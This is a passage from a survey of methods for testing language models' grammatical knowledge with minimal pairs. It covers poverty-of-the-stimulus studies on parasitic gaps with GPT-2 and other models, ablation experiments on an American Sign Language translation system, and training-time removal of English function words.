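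Neural networks are relevant to the claim about general-purpose learners. Wilcox and colleagues argue that their networks have no obvious built-in preference for human grammar, so their success on filler-gap dependencies is evidence against the argument in that case. Their smaller LSTM was trained on 90 million tokens, which they equate with the language an eight-year-old has heard, and it did about as well as GPT-3.

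Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accept that the networks succeed on simple sentences but argue that this does not settle the dispute. They tested two constructions in which an otherwise ungrammatical gap becomes acceptable because the sentence contains a second gap.

The first is the parasitic gap. "Which novel did the reviewer read before criticizing?" has a gap after "read" and another after "criticizing", and the second is possible only because of the first. Lan and colleagues used a harder type, "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which means that the speaker knows who will soon be annoyed by John's talking to them. The gap after "talking to" is inside a subject, which is an island, and the gap after "annoy" makes it acceptable. Filling the gap after "annoy", as in "annoy you soon", makes the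 sentence ungrammatical.

The second construction is across-the-board movement, in which both halves of a coordinated phrase have a gap, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". Filling the second gap, as in "annoy you soon", again makes the sentence ungrammatical. The ban on a gap in only one half is not absolute. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses ratings from an earlier study of 46 coordinated verb phrases, in which people's judgements varied by degrees. Many of the more acceptable cases had a first verb without an object, so they are weak evidence against the ban in sentences with "met".

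### A published item, step by step

Lan and colleagues counted a model as successful on a pair if its gap preference was positive when a filler was present. Because the critical words differ, they also applied a second criterion, that the gap preference should be higher with a filler than without. These are the surprisals, in bits, that GPT-2 gave one of their items, "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother (you) soon", and its counterpart "I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother (you) soon":

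| | "you" (no gap) | "soon" (gap) | Gap preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "who" | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
| With "that" | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

The first criterion requires a positive value in the top row, and −18.84 is far from it. That figure says little about grammar, since GPT-2 gives "you" a probability of about 1 in 18 and "soon" about 1 in 8 million, and the preference is nearly as strong in the bottom row, where "you" is correct. The difference in differences removes this baseline:

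−18.84 − (−17.57) = −1.27 bits

This is negative too, so GPT-2 fails both criteria. The columns show that "soon" is 0.36 bits less surprising after "who", as it should be. "You" should be more surprising after "who" but is 1.63 bits less surprising, which outweighs the small success at "soon". The failure therefore comes from the filled position, where the grammar's prediction is weaker.

The item's two rows differ in the filler and also in whether "Jennifer" fills the first gap, so the difference in differences does not isolate the effect of "who". Lan and colleagues needed the name to keep one of the "that" sentences grammatical.

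### Seven models and an enriched corpus

Lan and colleagues used templates to generate 8,064 items for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. They tested seven models, whose training data ranged from 8.6 million tokens of speech to children to about 400 billion tokens. GPT-3 did best on direct preference, with 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. No other model exceeded 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on across-the-board movement.

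Every model but one scored higher with the difference in differences. Lan and colleagues consider only GPT-3's and GPT-j's scores convincingly high. GPT-2 reached 68.8% on parasitic gaps, although it was trained on the equivalent of about 730 years of a child's linguistic experience.

A network might fail because its data are poor or because it is a poor learner. To tell these apart, Lan and colleagues took a model they had trained on English Wikipedia text, added 200 template sentences to that text, and trained the model again. The added sentences were simpler in structure than the test sentences. The model's difference-in-differences accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.2% on across-the-board movement and from 14.4% to 65.5% on parasitic gaps, but its direct preference on parasitic gaps stayed very low, at 5.3%. Because the model improved with richer data, they conclude that the original text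 was probably too poor, which would support the argument for innate biases. They call this conclusion tentative, and they trained only one model, from one seed.

A reading group's blog post, *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), objects that one learner's failure shows nothing about what a better learner could extract from the same text. This is right, and the retraining experiment only partly answers it, because a learner may improve when given explicit examples even though a better one would have needed only indirect evidence. The post also complains that Lan and colleagues discount GPT-3's successes because of its enormous training data but count failures by models with similarly unrealistic amounts of data. This asymmetry is justified, because a model that fails after 730 years of input would presumably also fail after five, while a model that succeeds after 10,000 years might not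 succeed after five.

Futrell and Mahowald consider it short-sighted to deny that language models have learned, or could learn, the key properties of language, and they list Lan and colleagues among those who do. The description fits Lan and colleagues badly, because they use the models to measure what a text contains and report that one model improved.

### New sentences for GPT-2

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, argue that these scores underestimate what GPT-2 has learned about parasitic gaps. APS stands for "argument from the poverty of the stimulus". In a companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), they identify problems in the older sentences. "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to", which removes the intended island, and subjects like "Bob's decision to dance with" are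 unusually complex.

Gemini 2.5 wrote new items with subjects like "the story about". The items were checked by hand, and GPT-2 was tested again on them. One item is "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely". The table gives GPT-2's accuracy on four sets of parasitic-gap items.

| Sentences | Items | Direct preference | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
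| Lan and colleagues' set | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| The same without "John's talking to" and similar phrases | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| First new set | 10 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Second new set | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Pistotti and colleagues started with 40 items and removed seven with unsuitable verbs, such as "believed", which cannot introduce a clause with "who". Each of the remaining 33 items had eight versions, one for every combination of including or omitting the filler, the first gap and the second gap. They could therefore change only "who" to "that" and compare the surprisal of identical words. The results are averages over the 33 items.

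| After "about" | After "damage" | Grammatical version | Result at the critical region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | "who" | 2.61 bits more surprising with "that" |
| "the politician" | Gap | "who" | 3.50 bits more surprising with "that" |
| Gap | "the campaign" | neither | 1.32 bits more surprising with "who" |
| "the politician" | "the campaign" | "that" | 4.22 bits more surprising with "who" |

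Three of the four results go in the direction the grammar predicts. The third row compares two ungrammatical sentences, "who the story about is likely to damage the campaign" and "that the story about is likely to damage the campaign", so the grammar makes no prediction. Pistotti and colleagues call this comparison exploratory but later write that GPT-2 distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in all four contexts. The direction of the third result is at least plausible, because the sentence with "that" is already ungrammatical at "is", while the one with "who" could still have been grammatical until "the campaign" appeared.

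### The measure or the sentences?

Pistotti and colleagues blame both the old sentences and the difference in differences, which they think obscures what a model has learned. The evidence points mainly to the sentences. The difference in differences also favours GPT-2 on the 33 new items, at 87.9%. It gave 68.8% on the old items, so the change must come from the items. They did not run their four comparisons on the old sentences, and the published item with "you" and "soon" shows that comparing identical words would not always turn a failure into a success.

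By contrast, the direct preference score's rise from 5.6% to 51.5% is probably mostly an effect of vocabulary. In the old sentences, the word filling the gap was "you", "us" or "Kim", and on average it had about 11.5 bits less surprisal than the adverb that signals a gap. In the new ones, it can be a phrase like "the campaign", which is much less predictable than "you". This change would raise the gap preference even if GPT-2 handled parasitic gaps no better. Pistotti and colleagues themselves say that a score at chance on this measure is not informative about the model's abilities.

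We do not know which property of the old sentences lowered the score. Removing the ambiguous phrases raised the difference-in-differences score by only about four points. The rest of the gain could come from simpler subjects, different verbs, or the use of a language model to write the new sentences, which may make them easier for other models. The new sets are also small, and GPT-2 is the only model tested on them.

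Even on the new items, a simple rule of expecting objects to be missing after "who" would produce all four results. Lan and colleagues concede that a similar rule could satisfy their second criterion. To exclude such a rule, the test would need sentences in which "who" already has its gap and a second gap would be ungrammatical. In "I know who is likely to damage severely", for example, the rule would wrongly favour a missing object.

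The four results also give some evidence that GPT-2 handles parasitic gaps less well than ordinary ones. The two effects of "who" after "damage" add up to 7.72 bits when "the politician" fills the first position, but 3.93 bits when there is a gap after "about". The first gap may reduce the expectation that "who" creates, which is correct for an ordinary filler but not for one that needs a second gap.

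These results don't settle whether a child's input is rich enough to teach parasitic gaps, because GPT-2 had far more input than a child. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English and good in Norwegian, but GPT-4 also had far more input than a child. Testing the improved sentences on models trained on a child's amount of text could settle the question.

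Yang and colleagues ran such a test for ordinary islands. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly what children hear by the age of five, after removing direct evidence for the constructions under test. The sentences in each island pair use the same words and differ only in where the gap is, as in "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" and "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", which avoids the problem of different critical words. A Transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2, scored 68% after 10 million words and 72% after 50 million, while GPT-2 scored 95%. Children show sensitivity to some islands from about the age of three. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to such knowledge, but that their networks learn less efficiently than children.

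### Does the knowledge carry over between constructions?

Linguists usually explain questions, relative clauses and parasitic gaps with one abstract mechanism. A model could pass separate tests on each construction without having such a general mechanism.

A 2025 conference abstract, *Evaluating LLMs for abstract linguistic generalization using English parasitic gaps*, tested this with priming, the tendency to reuse a structure just encountered. The study put either a sentence with a parasitic gap or a control sentence without one before each of two targets, "Which novel did the reviewer read before criticizing?" and the same question ending in "criticizing it". The measure is again a difference in differences, here the change in the model's preference between the targets when the parasitic-gap sentence replaces the control.

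In people, a sentence with a parasitic gap made further parasitic gaps more likely, by 11 percentage points, but across-the-board sentences like "Which novel did the reviewer read and criticize?" did not. In all twelve language models, both kinds of sentence made parasitic gaps more likely. In people, parasitic gaps in relative clauses also primed parasitic gaps in questions, about as strongly as one question primed another. Only five of the models showed this priming for both kinds of relative clause tested, and it was much weaker than their priming between questions. The models seem to respond more to superficial resemblance between sentences, and less to shared abstract structure, than people do.

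Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a small GPT-2-style model as it trained on about 100 million words of child-appropriate text. They compared questions ("Who did the teacher like?") with topicalization ("The author, the teacher liked"), which is almost absent from speech to children. For each construction, they searched the model's hidden states for a single direction that encodes the presence of a filler. They copied the value along that direction from a sentence with a filler into one without, and measured how much the model's next-word prediction shifted towards a gap. If the two constructions share a representation, a direction found with one should also shift predictions in the other.

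The shift was close to zero after 1 million tokens (0.8 on the logarithmic scale) and about 3 after 10 million. After 100 million, it was 10.6 within questions and 9.8 within topicalization, compared with 7.8 from topicalization to questions and 6.2 from questions to topicalization. This suggests a representation that is partly shared and partly specific to each construction. Contrary to the paper's prediction, transfer was better from the rare construction (topicalization) to the common one (questions).

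Desai and Nair conclude that next-word prediction alone is not enough to learn such generalizations from human-like input, because children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), Howitt, Nair and colleagues had similarly found that adding examples of one construction to an LSTM's training data did not improve its performance on others. However, a study of the much larger Pythia-6.9B found shared structure across seven filler-gap constructions, so the limit may lie in the amount of data. Desai and Nair also took their measurements at full stops and question marks, so some of the difference between the two constructions may come from punctuation.

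## Removing a cue at test time

A crossed design can show that a cue changes a model's predictions. A test-time ablation tests whether the model depends on that cue. Researchers remove or mask the cue in the input of a model trained with it, run the same pairs again and compare accuracy with and without the cue.

If the model depends on the cue, accuracy should fall on the phenomena that need it and hold on the others. An ablation with this result is selective. A fall on every phenomenon would tell us much less, because almost any damage to the input could cause it. Selectivity is another difference in differences:

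selectivity = fall in accuracy where the cue is needed − fall in accuracy elsewhere

If accuracy drops from 80% to 55% on a phenomenon that needs the cue and from 80% to 75% on one that does not, the selectivity is 20 points.

### Masking, deleting, replacing and shuffling

In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the cue might be the word "that". Masking replaces it with a blank, so every other word keeps its position. Deleting removes it and closes the gap, which gives "The farmer the parents love swims". Replacing puts something uninformative or misleading in its place. Shuffling keeps every word but scrambles the order, which removes word order as a cue.

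Marvin and Linzen's comparison of sentences with and without "that" was an unusually clean deletion because English allows both versions. Most deletions leave a sentence that nobody would write, such as "The keys to cabinet are on table".

Different ways of removing a cue can give different results. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares two methods on a system that judges a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face. The first deletes the most influential word of each utterance and runs the shortened text through the model. The second keeps the full text and masks only the encoding of that word, the list of numbers the model computed for it. The two methods agreed moderately on the intensity of the sentiment and weakly on the probabilities of the sentiment classes. One reason is that the encodings of the neighbouring words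 still contain traces of the masked word. Deletion also has the side effect of moving the later words to new positions.

Researchers can't simply delete part of an image or video, so they have to replace it or hide it from the model. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of doing this, including black patches, grey patches, blurring and blocking the model's access to that part of the input. Only blocking avoids adding something new, such as a black patch, that the model can respond to.

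A mask can also reveal the cue it is meant to hide. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, masked the hands in sign language videos with software that traced their outline, so a model might still recognise the handshape from the hole. When they repeated the experiment with rectangular boxes, the systems lost roughly ten more percentage points of their original scores, but the order of the conditions stayed the same.

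Replacing the whole input tests something slightly different from removing it. Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, ran sign language translation systems with the right video, with no video and with the wrong video. Without a video, a system can only guess from its knowledge of the written language, whereas with the wrong one it may follow misleading evidence. They count a word as based on the video only if it is more probable with the right video than with either no video or the wrong one.

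### A test set for sign language translation

Karabüklü and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier examples about questions and numbers, apply test-time ablation to minimal pairs. Sign language suits the method because its cues are physically separate, so a researcher can cover one and leave the rest visible. The hands carry most of the content, while the eyebrows, mouth, head and upper body add grammatical and lexical information.

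The test set has 1,275 videos in American Sign Language. They come from a collection of 2,048 utterances by four signers, in which linguists had already annotated the signs and the facial and body movements. Each video has two grammatical English translations, a correct one and an incorrect one that differs from it in one linguistic phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Pairs | Main cues | Right translation | Wrong translation |
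|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 119 | Hands | The movie starts at 7 | The movie starts at 8 |
| Fingerspelling | 170 | Hands | Ann hates fish | Beth hates fish |
| Classifiers | 150 | Hands | Are the friends going out? | Is the friend going out? |
| Conditionals | 205 | Hands, raised eyebrows | If I see my friend | When I see my friend |
| Negative sentences | 104 | Hands, headshake | Bob hasn't sent the letter | Bob has sent the letter |
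| Positive sentences | 104 | Hands | Bob read a book | Bob didn't read a book |
| Wh-questions | 123 | Hands, lowered eyebrows | When did father arrive home? | How did father arrive home? |
| Yes-no questions | 150 | Raised eyebrows | Are Jen and Joe married? | Jen and Joe are married |
| Statements | 150 | Hands | All the men left together | Did all the men leave together? |

Signers use fingerspelling, which spells out a written word letter by letter, mostly for names and technical terms. A classifier is a sign whose handshape shows a property of the thing it refers to, such as its size, shape or number.

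The system under test has two parts. The first, which *SHuBERT* (2024) describes, turns the video into features. It receives four streams (left hand, right hand, face and body pose) and was trained on about 1,000 hours of signing to fill in hidden stretches. The second, ByT5, writes the English translation one byte (for English text, one character) at a time.

The score is the mean surprisal per byte, given the video:

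S(s | F) = (1/n) × Σ −log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, F)

Here F stands for the features of the video, n for the number of bytes in the sentence and xₜ for the byte at position t.

Like any mean, this score can favour the longer translation. For example, adding "n't" to "Bob has sent the letter" makes it three bytes longer. Karabüklü and colleagues do not report results for the total.

### Covering the hands, the face and the body

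The researchers located the eyes, mouth, hands and body with image-analysis software and greyed out selected regions. The eight ablations removed the eyes and eyebrows, the mouth, the whole face, the hands, the hands and mouth, the hands and face, the hands and body, and the face and body. The researchers split the conditionals and the yes-no questions into two subsets each, according to whether the hands also marked the conditional or question. The table shows minimal-pair accuracy for the full video and five of the ablations.

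| Phenomenon | Full video | No eyes or eyebrows | No mouth | No face | No hands | Hands only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87% | 82% | 78% | 77% | 61% | 75% |
| Fingerspelling | 78% | 75% | 70% | 72% | 49% | 68% |
| Classifiers | 63% | 62% | 59% | 59% | 51% | 53% |
| Wh-questions | 75% | 74% | 76% | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Negative sentences | 80% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 69% | 71% |
| Positive sentences | 65% | 68% | 62% | 66% | 34% | 53% |
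| Conditionals, hands and face or body | 70% | 72% | 66% | 70% | 56% | 72% |
| Conditionals, face or body only | 68% | 68% | 68% | 70% | 60% | 76% |
| Statements | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Yes-no questions, hands and eyebrows | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Yes-no questions, eyebrows only | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 15% | 10% |

Covering the hands had the largest effect, and the effect was selective. Accuracy fell by 29 points on fingerspelling, to chance, but by only 8 points (four pairs out of 50) on conditionals that the hands do not mark. The paper describes this smaller fall as significant in one place and not significant in another. A change of four pairs is too small to be significant, so the second description must be right, but 50 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

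Covering the eyes and eyebrows did not cause the expected drop in accuracy on the three phenomena that they help to mark. Accuracy on wh-questions went from 75% to 74%, and neither group of conditionals got worse. Covering the mouth lowered accuracy by 9 points on numbers and 8 on fingerspelling, both of which linguists assign to the hands. Covering the rest of the face as well made little further difference. Karabüklü and colleagues suggest that signers sometimes mouth the English word while they sign it, which would help the system tell similar signs apart. They could not check this because the videos have no annotations for mouthing.

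*The Importance of Facial Features in Vision-based Sign Language Recognition* (Pham and Avramidis, 2025) also found the mouth more useful than the eyes. Pham and Avramidis trained two kinds of neural network to recognise 12 signs of German Sign Language from different parts of the video. One network was right 81% of the time with the body alone, 83% with the eyes added and 88% with the mouth added. The other gained nothing from the eyes and a little from the mouth. The eyes matter more for grammar than for telling individual signs apart, so we can learn little about questions from this experiment. But it suggests why training on translation may do little to make a system use the eyebrows, since translation mostly depends on identifying the signs.

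### Default preferences

The system failed the yes-no questions for a different reason, since it failed them even with the full video. It prefers English statements. This preference is visible because the test set has the same contrast in both directions, with the statement wrong in one set and right in the other. The two accuracies average about 52%, close to what a system would score if it ignored the video and nearly always chose the statement.

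With a preference this strong, comparing accuracy with the eyebrows visible and covered can't show whether the system uses them. Suppose it has a default preference of 10 bits for statements, and raised eyebrows shift its predictions 3 bits towards the question. The surprisal difference on a question is then 3 − 10 = −7 bits with the eyebrows visible and −10 bits with them covered. Accuracy is zero both times, although the system responds to the eyebrows. Removing a cue can lower accuracy only if the system was getting some answers right because of it, and here it got hardly any questions right to begin with. A default preference can also produce scores near 100%, so the system's 96% on statements without the hands doesn't mean that it understood the signing.

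Reversed pairs also change the conclusion about negation. Without the hands, accuracy fell only from 80% to 69% on negative sentences, but from 65% to 34% on positive ones. The system therefore chose the negative translation about two-thirds of the time whether or not the signer had negated anything (69% of negative videos and 66% of positive ones). The average of the two accuracies fell from 72.5% to 51.5%, so almost all of the system's ability to detect negation depended on the hands. This average only approximates a properly counterbalanced item, because the two sets contain different sentences.

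The conditionals have no reversed set, so "if" is right and "when" is wrong in every pair. A system that favoured "if" would do well without reading the video, and the scores suggest a bias of this kind. In 50 of the videos, only the face and body mark the conditional. Accuracy on these videos was 76% with both covered, higher than with the full video. The hands may still give hints, because some events are more likely than others to follow "if", but these hints cannot be the intended cue. Testing videos whose correct translation contains "when" would distinguish a bias towards "if" from the use of such hints.

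A better design would keep the two English sentences the same and change the video. A signer would produce both "Are Jen and Joe married?" and "Jen and Joe are married". For each video, the researcher would compute the difference in surprisal between the two English sentences, then subtract one difference from the other. The model's preference for statements is the same in both differences, so it cancels, as in a crossed design.

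If there is no second video, the model's preference without any video can serve as the baseline. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) develops this correction for systems that match pictures to captions.

 In some benchmarks, a language model that never received the picture could often pick the right caption, because the wrong captions were odd sentences. The correction in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* subtracts some or all of a sentence's log-probability without the picture from its log-probability with it. If the researcher subtracts all of it, the result for a minimal pair is

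corrected difference = surprisal difference with the video − surprisal difference without it

In the invented example, this would be −7 − (−10) = 3 bits, which equals the effect of the eyebrows if they are the only relevant cue in the video.

The default preference is also worth reporting. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) scores it as the probability a text-only model gives to its preferred answer, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct answer. If the preferred answer has probability 0.3 and the correct answer 0.1, the score is 0.75. None of the eight ablations in the sign language study removed the whole video, so we do not know the system's exact default for each phenomenon.

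### Comparison with a translation metric

Developers usually evaluate translation systems by comparing their output with a reference translation. BLEURT, a widely used metric, is a trained model that estimates how similar the two are in meaning. To see whether minimal pairs add anything to this kind of evaluation, Karabüklü and colleagues had the system translate every video freely and scored the translations with BLEURT.

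With the full video, BLEURT scores varied little between phenomena, from 0.41 to 0.54. Yes-no questions marked only by the eyebrows scored 0.52, one of the best results, although the system chose the right sentence in only 9% of those pairs. The correlation between BLEURT and success on the pairs ranged from −0.17 to 0.36, depending on the phenomenon. One translation shows why the correlation is weak. For "Why do you have to move out of San Diego?", the system produced "Why do you think this is ASL?". The question word is right but the rest is wrong, so the BLEURT score is only 24.4 out of 100.

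But BLEURT also detected a failure that the pairs didn't show. Covering the hands lowered the BLEURT score on statements from 0.51 to 0.27, while minimal-pair accuracy only fell from 97% to 96%. The system could no longer translate these videos properly, but its preference for statements still gave the right answer on the pairs. BLEURT therefore complements minimal pairs by measuring how much of the message gets through, while the pairs test whether one particular contrast does.

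Masking the hands can have relatively little effect on other metrics. BLEU-4 counts the sequences of up to four words that a translation shares with its reference. Three of the six systems that Ranum and colleagues tested on German weather forecasts kept 80% to 83% of their BLEU-4 scores with both hands masked, partly because function words are easy to guess. When random noise replaced the video, the systems still produced 69% as many of the reference's function words as they had with the video, but only 7% to 16% as many of its content words.

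They therefore developed a measure in which a language model answers questions about the content of each translation. With the hands masked, the same system designs kept 64% to 80% of their scores on German weather forecasts but only 4% to 16% on everyday sentences in Chinese Sign Language. An ablation result thus describes a trained system on a particular set of videos. The American Sign Language system might depend less on the hands if its topics were as predictable as those of weather forecasts.

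### Missing information or strange input?

The main objection to test-time ablation is that it creates input unlike the model's training data. Accuracy could fall because the model has lost information it needs, or only because the input is unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes this point about images with blacked-out pixels and proposes retraining the model on the altered images before testing it.

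Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed the network's answers towards one class. The negation results may include a similar shift. The system chose the negative translation for 57.5% of the positive and negative videos combined when it saw the full video, and for 67.5% when the hands were covered. Averaging the two directions guards against such a shift, provided it is about equally large in both.

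Two experiments measure how much the objection matters. Albanie, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *BSL-1K*, trained a network to recognise individual signs in British Sign Language:

| Training videos | Test videos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 65.6% |
| Full | Mouth masked | 34.7% |
| Mouth masked | Mouth masked | 46.8% |

Masking the mouth only at test time lowered the score by 31 points. Retraining the network without the mouth recovered 12 of those points but not the other 19, so a little over a third of the drop did not come from information that only the mouth could provide. The mouth is probably less important in ordinary signing than these results suggest, because the researchers found their examples by searching for signers who visibly mouthed the word.

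O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, ran a similar comparison on text. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia and altered the more distant part of the context, leaving the most recent words intact. They measured the share of the context's useful information that each alteration removed:

share removed = (surprisal with altered context − surprisal with full context) / (surprisal without that context − surprisal with full context)

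A value of 0 means the alteration did no harm, and 1 means the altered context was useless. For models trained and tested on the altered text, deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed only 13% of the useful information from the distant context. Making such deletions only at test time caused a much larger loss, even though that model had been trained to expect blanks. Scrambling the order of words within groups of three did little damage either way. A test-time ablation can therefore greatly exaggerate the importance of one cue but be about right for another.

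*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that retraining produces a different model, so findings about it may not hold for the original. Test-time ablation tests whether a finished model relies on a cue, while retraining tests whether a model could do without it. If accuracy falls only under test-time ablation, the model may have relied on a cue whose information was also available elsewhere. If accuracy falls only after retraining, the cue may have helped the model learn something that it can later do without the cue.

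### Retraining without the face

Karabüklü and colleagues trained two new versions of their system, one without the face and one with only the hands. For each, they retrained the video component from scratch and combined it with ByT5. They then trained the two together, first on about 800,000 loosely matched pairs of video and English text and then on about 200,000 more accurate ones. They tested each version on input with the same parts missing.

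| Phenomenon | Full video | Face covered at test | Trained without face | Only hands visible at test | Trained with hands only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87% | 77% | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| Fingerspelling | 78% | 72% | 74% | 68% | 64% |
| Classifiers | 63% | 59% | 63% | 53% | 58% |
| Wh-questions | 75% | 76% | 54% | 72% | 63% |
| Negative sentences | 80% | 77% | 81% | 71% | 76% |
| Positive sentences | 65% | 66% | 62% | 53% | 62% |
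| Conditionals, hands and face or body | 70% | 70% | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Conditionals, face or body only | 68% | 70% | 72% | 76% | 46% |
| Statements | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Yes-no questions, hands and eyebrows | 4% | 5% | 9% | 4% | 7% |
| Yes-no questions, eyebrows only | 9% | 9% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

If strange input had caused the drops at test time, retraining should have reversed them. It did not consistently reverse them, and Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between training and testing does not explain their results. Numbers are the best evidence for this. Accuracy without the face was 77% in one experiment and 76% in the other, so the face appears to contribute about ten points that the system cannot recover from the hands and body. The preference for statements also survived retraining, as we would expect if it comes from the English text.

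The two methods agree to within four points on nine of the eleven rows for the face. They disagree sharply on the other two, and Karabüklü and colleagues leave the reasons to future work.

Accuracy on wh-questions was 76% with the face covered at test time, but 54% when the system was trained without the face. Perhaps seeing the face during training helps the system learn the question signs, for example because signers mouth "where" while signing it, and the trained system can then recognise the signs from the hands alone. The result for the version trained on only the hands is evidence against this, because it scored 63% with neither the face nor the body to learn from.

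The score on conditionals that the hands also mark went the other way, rising from 70% with the face covered at test time to 89% after training without it. A system that never receives the face might learn to pay more attention to the hand sign for "if", but the version trained with only the hands should then have improved too, and it scored 61%. The other conditionals reached only 72%, which is evidence against a stronger default preference for "if", since that should have raised their score as well.

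The simplest explanation for both disagreements is that training runs with different seeds can produce systems with different default preferences. The study reports only one result for each training condition and does not estimate how much it would vary. Several runs per condition would show whether 54% and 89% are typical.

The two methods disagree most on the 50 conditionals marked only by the face or body. Accuracy was 76% when everything but the hands was covered at test time, and 46% when the model was retrained with only the hands. Linguists would predict this roughly chance-level result from the retrained model, since its input contains no marking of the conditional.

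Karabüklü and colleagues did not train a version without the hands, so their largest effects come only from removing the hands at test time. This matters little for fingerspelling, because the letters appear only on the hands and a retrained system could at best read some of the words from the lips. It matters more for negation, because signers often shake their heads when they negate a sentence. A system trained without the hands might learn to use the headshake and score above the 51.5% that the original system averaged when the hands were removed at test time.

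## Removing a cue from the training data

Training-time ablation removes a cue before a model has learned anything. A researcher copies a training corpus, deletes, scrambles or moves the cue in the copy, trains one group of models on the original and another on the copy, and compares their accuracy on the same minimal pairs. If the second group does worse, the cue helped the first group learn the phenomenon. Retraining the sign language system without the face was an experiment of this kind.

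### Keeping everything else the same

The two corpora should differ only in the cue, just as the two sentences of a minimal pair should differ only in the property under test. Suppose the cue is English function words, which are short grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "is". The altered corpus should have the same content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) as the original, because a model that has rarely seen "antagonize" will do badly on pairs containing it, regardless of how the function words were changed. It should also have about the same amount of text, because models generally improve with more text.

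The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is harder to control because it also learns from a corpus. A tokenizer built for ordinary English would break invented function words into fragments, which would put the model at a disadvantage unrelated to grammar. Researchers can instead build a new tokenizer for each corpus, using the same procedure and vocabulary size.

Each corpus also needs several runs with different seeds, so that researchers can compare the difference between corpora with the differences between runs.

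Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model fits text, is 2 to the power of the mean surprisal per token. It cannot compare models trained on different corpora, because some corpora are harder for any model to predict. Suppose one corpus replaces every function word with one of 116, chosen at random with equal probability. Even a perfect model has a surprisal of log₂ 116, or 6.9 bits, at each function word. In a corpus with only five function words, a good model averages at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, at those positions. A model trained on the second corpus could have lower perplexity even if it had learned less about agreement.

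Separate tokenizers also make perplexities hard to compare, because perplexity is an average per token. Many researchers therefore divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text, which gives bits per byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure still depends on the tokenizer, even for untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each token is more surprising but the text needs fewer tokens, and these two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best.

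Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 models with the same number of layers and the same training documents but different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and accuracy on BLiMP was only 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.31). This may be partly because the models' scores differed little more than those from repeated runs of a single model would. But the theory of message and error also predicts a weak correlation, since much of a sentence's surprisal comes from its message, and that part cancels within a pair.

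### Seven versions of English

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, used altered corpora to find out how function words help a model learn grammar. Earlier research on language learning had pointed to three useful properties. Function words are very frequent, each occurs with particular kinds of phrase, and they stand at the edges of phrases. Yang and colleagues confirmed that all three properties hold across 186 languages, then disrupted them one at a time in English Wikipedia text.

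The study used 116 function words (determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs). It excluded pronouns because deleting "him" would remove a participant in the event as well as a cue to the sentence's structure. The table shows the sentence "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" in each version of the training data, and the BLiMP accuracy of models trained on that version.

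| Version of the corpus | Example | 5-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural function words | a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden | 55.5% | 72.7% |
| None | dog happily chasing dog garden | 54.1% | 60.7% |
| Only five | the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden | 55.4% | 70.9% |
| About 1,200 invented ones | thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden | 52.8% | 69.7% |
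| Chosen by the next word | by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Shuffled identities | by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| Displaced positions | a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden | 54.5% | 69.7% |

In the version with five function words, one word stands for all the determiners, another for all the auxiliaries, and so on. In the version with about 1,200, each original word has ten invented substitutes. In the version with displaced positions, function words move from the edge of a phrase to beside the word they depend on.

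All versions had the same content words and the same distribution of sentence lengths, except that deleting the function words made sentences shorter. For each version, Yang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on about 76 million words, using three seeds and a new tokenizer with 32,768 tokens.

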